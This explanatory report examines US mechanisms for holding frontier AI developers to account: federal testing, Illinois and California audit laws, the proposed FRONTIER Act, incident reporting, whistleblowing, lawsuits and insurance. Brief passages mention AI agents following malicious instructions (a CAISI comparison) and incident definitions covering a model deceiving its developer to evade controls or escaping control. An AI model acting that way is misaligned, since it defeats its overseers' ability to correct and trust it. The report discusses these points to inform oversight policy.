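The federal checks differ from a private audit in what they examine and in who can rely on the result.

| Check | What the checker examines | Can the company refuse? | Who learns the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI test | Mainly whether a model creates security risks | Formally, yes | The government and usually the developer; sometimes the public |
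| Assessment under an FTC settlement | Whether the company keeps to the settlement | No | The company and the FTC |
| Private audit of the kind Brundage and colleagues propose | The whole company, including its governance | Yes, unless a law or contract requires it | Directors and executives; the public gets a summary |

Government testers can use classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that a private auditor would struggle to obtain, and they don't depend on the developer for fees. Thirty days is much longer than some outside evaluators have had with a new model, but shorter than the several months an AAL-2 audit would take. Testing a model also can't show whether the company protects its weights or listens to its safety staff. The maker of the hospital chatbot could expect no testing by CAISI, because a missing drug warning doesn't threaten national security.

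The government's interests also affect what the public hears. In September 2025, CAISI published a detailed comparison of American models with those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents running on the American models. The finding may well be right and was useful to anyone choosing a model. But the Commerce Department also promotes American technology abroad, so readers have less reason to trust it to publish an equally unflattering comparison of American companies. A private auditor with a right to publish would be a useful check, if it were independent enough to risk offending the companies.

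The NTIA suggested in 2024 that the government could build up its own ability to test AI and also make sure private auditors did their work properly. CAISI could rerun a random sample of private auditors' tests, as engineering colleges did with pollution readings in Gujarat, without auditing every company itself. This would only work if companies had audits, which federal policy still leaves up to them.

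## What do the state audit laws and the FRONTIER Act require?

State legislators have been trying to require audits of AI companies since 2024. That year California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill for the largest AI models. From 2026, it would have made developers hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they were following the bill's safety rules. The state would have written binding rules for the audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting mainly to its scope rather than to the audits. He said it covered models because of their size and cost, whether or not people used them for anything risky, and that this could give the public a false sense of security.

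Legislators kept removing audit clauses from later bills. An early draft of New York's RAISE Act had one, but the final law doesn't require audits, according to the law firm Cooley. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes similar removals in California. SB 53, the state's law on frontier developers, lost its annual audit requirement during drafting, and bills on companion chatbots and on AI in health care lost their audit requirements too. The committee quotes a letter in which four business groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent", which may explain the removals.

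In 2026 Illinois required audits, while California moved to organise the auditors first. In Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which would require two kinds of outside check and override state audit requirements.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | FRONTIER Act: compliance audit | FRONTIER Act: adequacy assessment |
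|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law; audits start in January 2028 | Law; audits stay voluntary | Bill | Bill |
| Who is checked | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Anyone who volunteers | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Frontier developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
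| Against what | The act's rules on safety frameworks and disclosure | Depends on the audit | The company's own framework | Whether the framework and safeguards keep catastrophic risk acceptable |
| How often | Every year | No set interval | Every year | At least every six months |
| By whom | An auditor the company chooses | A registered auditor, or an IVO the state has designated | An auditor the company chooses | A federally licensed IVO the company chooses |
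| What the public sees | A summary and a redacted report | SB 813 requires no published audit report | A summary and a redacted report | A summary and a redacted report |
| What follows a bad result | No automatic penalty, but the state can sue if the company broke the law | No set consequence | No automatic penalty, but the government can sue if the company broke the law | The company must respond to the recommendations; the government can suspend a model if a catastrophe is imminent |

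### Illinois: an audit every year

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The bill had passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it publicly. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the Trump administration strongly opposes such state laws. The Daily Herald reports that Pritzker told reporters Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to.

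Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) puts its heaviest duties on large frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. From 1 January 2028, each large developer must publish a frontier AI framework, follow it, and hire an auditor every year. A company that first crosses the revenue threshold later has 90 days before it must hire an auditor.

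The act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. The company must publish within 30 days of receiving the report, so if an audit begins in January 2028 and takes eight months, the public may see nothing until October.

The company chooses the auditor, who doesn't need a licence from the state. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, and must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. Since nobody has yet written detailed, widely accepted criteria for frontier AI, the first auditors will have a lot of freedom to decide what a proper audit is.

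Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the company can't make the auditor's fee depend on the audit's result. Anthropic therefore couldn't hire Goodfire as an auditor while it held a stake in Goodfire, but OpenAI could, even though Anthropic is one of its main competitors. The act doesn't require a cooling-off period for people who move between the company and the auditor, and it doesn't expressly stop the auditor from also selling advice to the company.

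Auditors can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of anything the company publishes under the act. The company can make them work on its premises and forbid them to take notes or make copies. The access clause doesn't mention staff interviews or model tests. A cooperative company would presumably allow both, but the clause leaves room for a company to argue that the auditor is entitled only to documents. The audit would then be shallower than even the AAL-1 check that Brundage and colleagues propose as a minimum.

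### What counts as "substantially complied"

The auditor's report must describe whether the company has "substantially complied" with section 10 of the act, which covers frameworks, disclosures and the audit itself. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so the audit doesn't have to cover it. The report must also explain any material deviations, recommend improvements, assess the company's internal controls, list the people who did the audit and their conflicts of interest, and include the lead auditor's signature.

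The act doesn't define "substantially complied". In the earlier example, 50 of a company's 5,000 accesses to model weights that year lacked the required second approval. One auditor might consider 99% to be substantial compliance, and a stricter one might not. The lenient auditor would still have to report the missing approvals as a deviation if they seemed material, but the auditor decides that too.

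A bigger limitation is that the audit mostly checks whether a company follows its own framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including danger thresholds, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models internally. But the act doesn't say where a threshold should be or how secure the weights should be. A company could set its threshold very high and keep to it. It could also loosen a rule it keeps breaking, provided it published the new version and a justification within 30 days. An auditor who only had to judge compliance would have no grounds for failing the company in either case.

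### What happens after a bad audit in Illinois

The company must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy of the report. It must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. It can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger public safety, national security or its own cybersecurity if published. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can.

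In the example, the public might learn that the auditor found a deviation in the company's access controls, but not that 50 approvals were missing. The attorney general might learn no more than the public, because the act lets the state see the report only with the permitted redactions. The state could presumably demand the full text after suing the company, but the redactions might hide the reason to sue.

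The company writes its own summary of the audit, and the auditor doesn't have to confirm that it is fair. However, the act bans materially misleading statements about whether a company is following its framework, so a summary that presented a bad audit as a good one would itself violate the act.

A company that breaks its own framework violates the act, so a bad audit report can give the attorney general grounds to sue. The report doesn't trigger a penalty automatically. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The same limits apply to a company that skips the audit, fails to publish a required document or doesn't report a serious incident. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, and the act doesn't give members of the public a right to sue.

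A penalty of $1 million is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. It is also roughly the least that Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-2 audit to cost, so a company that refused its first audit could pay about as much as one that complied. But refusing again could bring a penalty of up to $3 million, and people would notice. Illinois will publish a list of the large frontier developers that have registered with it, so those developers couldn't easily leave the public unsure whether the law covered them, the way New York's employers did.

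Lawyers are already advising developers on how to prepare for audits. Cooley warns that an audit report could lead regulators to problems or become evidence in a lawsuit. It advises companies to review the role of legal privilege, which can keep some communications with lawyers out of court. Levi and colleagues suggest a practice audit before 2028. Developers could then fix problems sooner, though the public wouldn't hear about them.

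### California: a register of auditors, but no duty to hire one

Illinois expects companies to find competent auditors, although AI auditing barely exists as a profession. California has started by developing the profession itself, with two bills that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. According to CIO Dive, they set up a framework for independent evaluations and audits of AI models.

CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists AB 1405 as a law on the registration of AI auditors. The law creates a state registry and sets requirements for people and organisations that offer or conduct AI audits, according to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* describes an earlier version, which would have applied only to audits required by a state statute. At the time, California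 had no statute requiring AI audits.

The second law, SB 813, covers IVOs, which California treats as auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. By 1 January 2028, the Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria for designating IVOs and the procedures for suspending or removing them. Applicants must explain their qualifications and the methods and measurements they would use. Once designated, they must report every year on their methods and any changes to their funding that affect their independence.

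An IVO may accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The company can't control the IVO's conclusions, but it chooses which IVO to hire. SB 813 also states that no developer has to hire one, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the framework voluntary.

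This could still help customers. A hospital could require an assessment by a designated IVO before buying a chatbot, without having to investigate the IVO.

A register could also remove the business groups' main objection to mandatory audits. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the two laws were a first step towards future auditing requirements, and that "2027 is going to be the year of the AI audit". The NTIA argued the opposite in 2024, that a requirement would make the auditing profession grow faster. Illinois and California are now testing both approaches, and an auditor that qualifies in California will have an obvious market in Illinois.

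### The legal protection that SB 813 lost

SB 813 began as a much more controversial bill. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) includes summaries of its successive versions. In 2025 the bill would have let the attorney general designate private bodies, then called multistakeholder regulatory organisations, to certify AI models and applications as safe. Certification would have helped developers in court, and this legal effect changed the most from draft to draft.

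The first of these drafts made certification an affirmative defence. If a certified model injured somebody or damaged property, the developer could have defended itself by showing that the model was certified at the time. The next draft weakened this to a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, meaning that a court would have assumed the developer had been careful enough unless the person suing proved otherwise.

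Suppose a patient bled after following a letter from a certified hospital chatbot. In an ordinary negligence case, the patient has to show that the maker was careless. Under the presumption, the patient would also have had to overcome the certificate, probably by showing what the certifier had missed. Many patients couldn't afford to do that, and the evidence would be in the maker's and certifier's files.

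There was a serious argument for the presumption, since companies needed a reason to seek voluntary certification. A developer that had paid for a demanding assessment and fixed the problems it revealed had also probably been more careful than its competitors. But critics saw the presumption as a liability shield that companies could buy. Developers would have chosen among competing certifiers, and a lenient certifier would have offered the same protection in court as a strict one. It would also have been strange to give this protection before anyone had agreed on how to test whether a model was safe.

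By January 2026, the bill no longer included the presumption. That month's version replaced the certifiers with IVOs under a new state commission, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). Fathom, an organisation that promotes the IVO model, sponsored the bill. The commission was also dropped after the California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough to set standards for everything from medicine to transport. Under the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A jury can hear that the chatbot passed its audit, along with evidence of the audit's limits, such as that the auditor spent three weeks on it and never spoke to a nurse.

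### Proposals in other states

Other states have considered versions of the same idea. Virginia's HB 797 concerns a study rather than an audit requirement. TechNet, a technology trade group that opposed SB 813, cited an IVO proposal in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut as signs of a growing patchwork of state approaches. It feared that developers would face several sets of best practices that might be technically incompatible. California may also legislate further, since Engadget reported in December 2026 on another proposal there, the California Assure Act.

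Only Illinois requires frontier developers to be audited, so no developer has yet had to satisfy two conflicting audit laws. TechNet's worry would become more serious if five states each required an annual audit costing several hundred thousand dollars or more. Illinois has slightly reduced the risk by letting developers comply through substantially equivalent federal rules, if any are adopted.

### The federal bill: two checks instead of one

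Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act in June 2026. It would have had licensed IVOs verify that every large frontier developer complied with the act and assess whether each developer's safety framework was good enough. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in its text dated 22 July, separates the two jobs and applies the harder one, assessing the framework, only to the biggest companies.

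The bill's compliance audit closely follows Illinois's. An auditor, subject to the same rules on competence, financial interests and fees, would check once a year whether a large frontier developer had substantially complied with its own framework. The bill improves on Illinois's law by giving the auditor timely access to personnel and systems as well as documents. It would also require the company to send the government an unredacted copy of anything it redacts for publication.

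The bill defines a large developer partly by its spending. A laboratory that had earned $100 million in three years and spent $3 billion on AI would need a federal audit, but would be exempt from Illinois's requirement because its revenue was too low. Counting spending seems sensible, since a model's dangers don't depend on its developer's revenue.

Very large developers would also have to hire an IVO to judge whether their framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards were adequate. This would cover the gap in Illinois's law. If a company followed a danger threshold that was too high, the compliance auditor would pass the company, but the IVO could say the threshold was wrong. The IVO would also have to consider models the company used only internally.

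A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license IVOs. Each applicant would submit a plan of its methods and show that it was independent of the AI industry. The company would still choose its own IVO from the licensed ones, so an IVO would have some reason to keep its client happy. Several provisions would counteract that incentive. The IVO would send its report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not soften a draft unless the IVO showed it one first. The Under Secretary could order another assessment to check the findings. And an IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified proved inadequately safeguarded, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy.

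The bill also protects IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed, except where wilful misconduct led to death or serious injury. An IVO that earned a few million dollars a year could not pay for a disaster costing billions, so without this protection perhaps nobody would take the job. But a merely careless IVO would risk only its licence. Unlike the early drafts of SB 813, the bill does not give developers this protection.

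### How much risk is acceptable

The IVO would have to decide whether a company had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each.

Suppose a new model would bring $50 billion in benefits but might cause a catastrophe costing $5 trillion. The expected loss equals the benefits if the probability of catastrophe is 1%. An IVO that estimated the probability at 0.5% would expect losses of $25 billion and pass the company, while one that estimated it at 2% would expect losses of $100 billion and fail it. Experts on AI risk disagree by far more than a factor of four, so the verdict could depend on which IVO the company hired.

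The definition also allows more risk as the benefits grow. If the benefits were $500 billion, a 9% chance of the same catastrophe would be acceptable. Many people would reject that tradeoff, particularly if the benefits went mostly to the company's customers and the risk fell on everyone else. A fixed limit on risk would avoid this but could also block a model that would save many lives. The Under Secretary would write minimum requirements for assessments. IVOs would badly need this guidance, which could narrow the range of answers they reach.

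### From a bad assessment to an order

If an IVO delivered its report on 1 March, the company would have until 15 March to describe what it would do about the recommendations. The IVO would then have a week to say whether the company's plan was enough. By 31 March the company would have to send the government a response that included the IVO's opinion, and publish a summary and a redacted report. If the attorney general or a participating state thought the redactions went too far, the Under Secretary would review them.

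However, the bill doesn't clearly require the company to follow the IVO's recommendations. Its penalties are much heavier than Illinois's, at up to $1 million for each day a violation continues, but they cover companies that don't hire an IVO, deny it access, miss a deadline or mislead the government. A company that cooperated fully and published an assessment showing serious problems might face no penalty if it didn't fix them. The Under Secretary could perhaps require some corrective action through regulations.

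An IVO that thought a catastrophe was imminent would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then issue a provisional order suspending or restricting the model, including its use inside the company, for up to 45 days. After that, the Secretary could suspend or restrict it for renewable periods of up to 90 days. Violators could be fined up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years. The company could ask for a hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order with adequate evidence.

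Officials could not use any other law to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This limit might have prevented an order like the export-control order against Anthropic in June 2026, depending on the reasons the government gave. Developers would also have rules and a right to appeal, which they lacked then. But many bad assessments would fall short of finding an imminent catastrophic risk, and their main consequence would be publicity.

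### What would happen to the state laws

The bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that put "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party audits and verification of how developers handle that risk, or incident reporting. An act of Congress could override such laws directly, unlike the president's December 2025 order against state AI laws.

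Illinois's audit requirement clearly falls within the second area. The ban on enforcing existing laws suggests that Congress would mean to include the state's obligations, though Illinois might argue that they weren't new because it had enacted them before Congress acted. California's two laws look safer, because SB 813 imposes no obligations on developers and AB 1405 regulates auditors. Local Law 144 should also survive, since it regulates employers and concerns bias rather than catastrophes. States could still pass laws to protect children from AI systems, so California could presumably require audits of companion chatbots for that purpose.

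States would keep a role in enforcement. A state attorney general could opt in to receive companies' reports and sue under the federal act, but the state's case would have to wait if the federal government sued over the same violation. This concession matters because a state could act when an administration friendly to the industry did not.

The timing is a greater weakness. The bill sets no later date for preemption, so Illinois could lose its audit requirement as soon as the president signs it. Federal compliance audits would begin up to a year afterwards. Very large developers wouldn't need an adequacy assessment until a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first IVO able to take on work, and the bill sets no deadline for licensing one. An administration that opposed these assessments could delay them for years by approving no applicants, while states were barred from filling the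 gap. Congress could fix this by letting state audit laws stand until the federal audits and assessments have started.

### Supporters, critics and rival plans

OpenAI is among the supporters of the FRONTIER Act. The bill's single national standard would spare developers the differing state rules that TechNet complains about. The bill would also give developers an expert judgment on whether their safeguards are good enough, which Illinois can't provide.

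State politicians have less faith in the federal government. When Newsom signed SB 813, McNerney said it was "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's safety risks. For people who agree, preemption would replace an existing law with one that depends on a Commerce Department whose leaders may change every four years. People who worry more about regulation can object that the federal bill would make private organisations judge a risk that nobody knows how to measure, and would let the government halt a model partly on the basis of those judgments.

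Anthropic has asked for more than either Illinois's SB 315 or the federal FRONTIER Act would provide. In a June 2026 essay quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Amodei compared frontier models to aeroplanes and argued that the government should block or reverse the release of models that fail safety tests. Under SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act, a developer can release a model before any auditor has examined it. Anthropic's accompanying proposal would also let evaluators publish their own reviews, with few restrictions beyond protecting confidential information. Under SB 315, the developer publishes the report after deciding what to redact.

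The FRONTIER Act was still a bill in early December 2026. It competes with the White House's voluntary accord and the Federation of American Scientists' plan for a clearinghouse, both from September. The bill's compulsory assessments would work well with the clearinghouse's neutral assignment, since each plan lacks the other's feature.

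## What else can hold AI developers to account?

The Illinois law that requires audits also makes developers publish safety documents and report serious incidents, and bars them from punishing whistleblowers. California and New York have similar laws that don't require audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, a law firm's alert, says the three laws have in effect become a national standard, because developers will operate their models in all three states. Lawsuits and insurance also put pressure on developers, including over harms these laws don't cover.

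Suppose a large frontier developer is about to release the chatbot that sometimes tells people who have missed a dose of a blood thinner to double the next one. An engineer on the company's health team has seen the bad advice in testing, but managers don't want to delay the launch.

### Frameworks and transparency reports

California's *SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a frontier AI framework and follow it. With each new model, they must also publish a transparency report that lists the model's intended uses, summarises its risk assessments and discloses how much outside evaluators were involved, so anyone can compare companies by launch day without waiting for an auditor. If a company breaks its framework or makes a materially misleading statement about it, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

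New York's RAISE Act will impose much the same duties from 1 January 2027. The amended version, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), also lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services write rules that require companies to report or publish more.

Like Illinois's act, neither law sets a minimum standard for the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by an advocacy group, points out that a company could publish a framework admitting that it does essentially nothing about these risks. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have banned companies from releasing models with unreasonable catastrophic risks, but the amended version contains no such ban.

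The chatbot's bad advice wouldn't have to appear in any of these documents. Both laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model that escapes control. Bad advice given to thousands of patients, one at a time, doesn't meet this definition, no matter how many of them die. The transparency report would help a little, because it must give people a way to contact the developer, which a pharmacist who noticed the problem could use.

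### Trust but verify

The main argument for these laws is that they produce evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes a dilemma for legislators. AI changes so quickly that early rules may lock in ineffective measures, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions, since they have much of the expertise, and makes them disclose the evidence behind those precautions. Government bodies are then supposed to verify the companies' claims, so that legislators have reliable evidence on which to base later rules. The approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned.

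Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify anything, so enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It quotes the California report's warning that "transparency alone is insufficient". The report illustrated this warning with the tobacco industry's record of distorting public understanding.

The text of SB 53 supports this criticism. Companies must regularly send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally, but they write these themselves. The law doesn't provide for an auditor or inspector to compare the summaries with the companies' records. This matters because, when METR compared Anthropic's public and private risk reports, it found that the public version sounded more certain than the company was.

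Singer and colleagues partly agree with the critics. They call SB 53 a first step and say California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI. (Several contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the law, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives incident reports.) Unverified disclosure still has some value, because a company that publishes a false claim risks a penalty if somebody exposes it, although without an auditor that person will usually have to be an employee.

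### Incident reports

An incident report can warn the government in time to limit the damage. The three states define a "critical safety incident" in nearly identical terms. Their definitions cover harm from a catastrophic risk, and deaths or injuries caused by stolen model weights or loss of control of a model. They also cover a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

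| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining, or having good reason to believe, that it occurred | 72 hours after having good reason to believe that it occurred |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
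| Who receives normal reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| First public summary | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

Suppose a company's engineers find good evidence of an incident on 1 March and confirm it on 10 March. In Illinois, the report would be due by 4 March. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident only on 10 March and report it as late as 25 March. A report filed within 72 hours will probably contain more mistakes, but all three states let companies amend their reports.

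Officials must review the companies' reports and may pass them to other parts of government. The public sees only anonymised totals. None of the three laws requires companies to carry out the kind of root-cause investigation METR has proposed.

A state emergency official told California legislators that the Hugging Face attack in July 2026 "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the state's law, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Nobody had died, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. The public learned of OpenAI's role because OpenAI disclosed it, five days after Hugging Face announced the breach. Arnold and Llerena, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, argue that the case shows a need for better rules on sharing information. In August, a coalition of 15 states publicly demanded transparency from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General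 Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Later that month, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026).

A lower threshold would have covered the attack, but officials would also have to sort through more reports of minor incidents. The lower threshold still wouldn't cover the blood-thinner advice unless legislators expanded the kinds of harm that count.

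### Employees who report dangers

Employees may have seen problems that an auditor would not know to ask about. SB 53 protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to employees who use it and share their reports with directors every quarter.

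The Illinois General Assembly included similar protections in SB 315, but without this rule on the burden of proof. New York's act has no whistleblower section.

California's special protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The engineer on the health team probably wouldn't qualify, and bad advice about a missed dose isn't a catastrophic danger under the act. California's general whistleblower law might still protect the engineer for reporting another violation, such as deceiving customers about the chatbot's safety. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (DLA Piper, 2026) describes a June draft of a federal bill that would extend protection to employees and contractors who report violations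 of any federal law or regulation on AI.

### The attorneys general's lawsuits

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, reinforces delusions and encourages some users to harm themselves or others, and that OpenAI misled consumers about its safety. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they want civil penalties, damages and court orders to change the product.

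OpenAI says it has built protections for children and will keep improving them. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the allegations may concern events before August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states say it is far from clear that the current version is safer.

One allegation closely resembles the blood-thinner case. In *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*, Opsahl (2026) reports that Iowa's petition cites parents who say that ChatGPT told their teenage son a combination of drugs was safe, and that he died after taking it. The incident-reporting rules in all three states would not cover a death like that, but a court can still consider it.

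Courts can also make a company hand over internal documents, compensate people and change its product, none of which an auditor can do. In June the Florida Attorney General accused OpenAI of suppressing internal safety warnings. The company's emails could help prove or disprove that.

### Could liability replace audits?

The case for liability is that nobody has to decide in advance what a safe model looks like. A company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to look for dangers, including ones no auditor would think of. It also knows its product best and can choose the cheapest way to make it safer.

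Suppose fixing the chatbot would cost $2 million, and the bad advice would otherwise cause 100 serious bleeds with an average loss of $200,000. If every patient won full compensation, the company would owe $20 million, so it would fix the chatbot even if nobody inspected it. If only five patients won, it would owe $1 million, and launching without the fix would be cheaper.

Many patients would never suspect the chatbot, and those who did would have to prove what it told them and that its advice caused the bleeding. An attorney general can partly solve this problem. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, says her state's law lets her act on behalf of all the Iowans who were hurt. She would still need evidence, which an audit or a flaw report could supply.

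Lawsuits are also slow. States sued Meta in 2023 over harm to young people, and Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement in August 2026. A chatbot might go through several versions in that time. The prospect of such a settlement can make other companies more careful before anyone is hurt, but only if they think they are likely to lose.

Some harms are too large for any company to compensate for. A 0.1% chance of a $5 trillion catastrophe is an expected loss of $5 billion. A developer worth $500 billion can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is only $500 million. Liability alone would give the developer too little reason to prevent the catastrophe, and the victims would receive at most a tenth of their losses.

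Some legislative changes would limit AI developers' liability, while others would expand it. According to Winshell's (2025) *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, SB 53 lost liability provisions on its way through the legislature. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill from SB 315, would shield a developer from liability for critical harms if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and hadn't caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. That would protect a careless developer that had published both documents, and would shield developers even more than the presumption of reasonable care dropped from SB 813. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft that would make it easier for injured people to sue AI developers.

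### Insurance

Insurance can make a developer pay for the risk of lawsuits before launch. Suppose the developer wants $100 million of cover for claims over medical advice. An insurer that knows little about the chatbot might assume a 4% chance of paying the full amount in a year, so it would need $4 million in premiums just to cover its expected losses. If a thorough audit lowered the estimate to 1%, the expected losses would fall to $1 million. A $500,000 audit could save the developer up to $3 million a year in premiums. If the auditor found the chatbot's advice to double a dose, the insurer could refuse cover until the developer fixed it.

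An insurer loses money if the auditor is too lenient, so it has a better reason than the developer to choose a strict one. American fire insurers set a precedent in the 1890s when they backed the electrical safety laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories. The AI Underwriting Company, which sets standards for auditors, is an early example in AI.

But insurance depends on liability, because a developer has little reason to insure against claims that nobody can win. The richest developers can pay ordinary claims themselves, some insurers won't cover AI harms at all, and no insurer could cover a $5 trillion catastrophe. The public might never see an audit that an insurer ordered.

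### Who would catch the dangerous advice?

| Mechanism | Could it catch the advice before release? | Who would learn of it? | What could happen next? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework and transparency report | Unlikely; the rules concern catastrophic risks | Nobody, unless the company volunteers it | The company launches as planned |
| Incident report to a state | No | Nobody, unless the company volunteers it | No official response |
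| Employee's report | Yes | Managers, and perhaps the attorney general | A fix, an investigation or retaliation |
| Broad private audit | Yes, if the auditor tests advice about medicines | Directors, then the public through a summary | A fix before launch, or a bad report |
| Insurer's audit | Yes, if the policy covers medical claims | The insurer and the company | A fix, a higher premium or no cover |
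| Flaw report | No, but perhaps before anyone is hurt | The developer, then other companies and the public | A fix and a warning to patients |
| Lawsuit | Rarely; it usually follows harm | The court, and often the public | Compensation, penalties or a court order |

The compulsory audits in Illinois would probably miss the advice, because they check compliance with rules on catastrophic risk. Government testing before release would probably miss it too, because it focuses on security.

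The mechanisms that could catch the flaw depend on one another. If a pharmacist reports it in April and a patient bleeds in June, the dated report helps prove the company knew. The engineer's test results would be stronger evidence, but the patient's lawyer may learn of them only if the engineer speaks up or a court orders the company to produce its records. The risk of losing such a case gives an insurer a reason to ask the company about medical errors before the next launch.

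If the chatbot gave expert help with a biological weapon instead, different mechanisms would matter most. The company's framework would have to address that danger, an Illinois auditor would check whether the company had followed the framework, and government testers might look for the danger before release. A pharmacist would be unlikely to notice the problem, and a lawsuit after an attack might come too late to compensate most of the victims.
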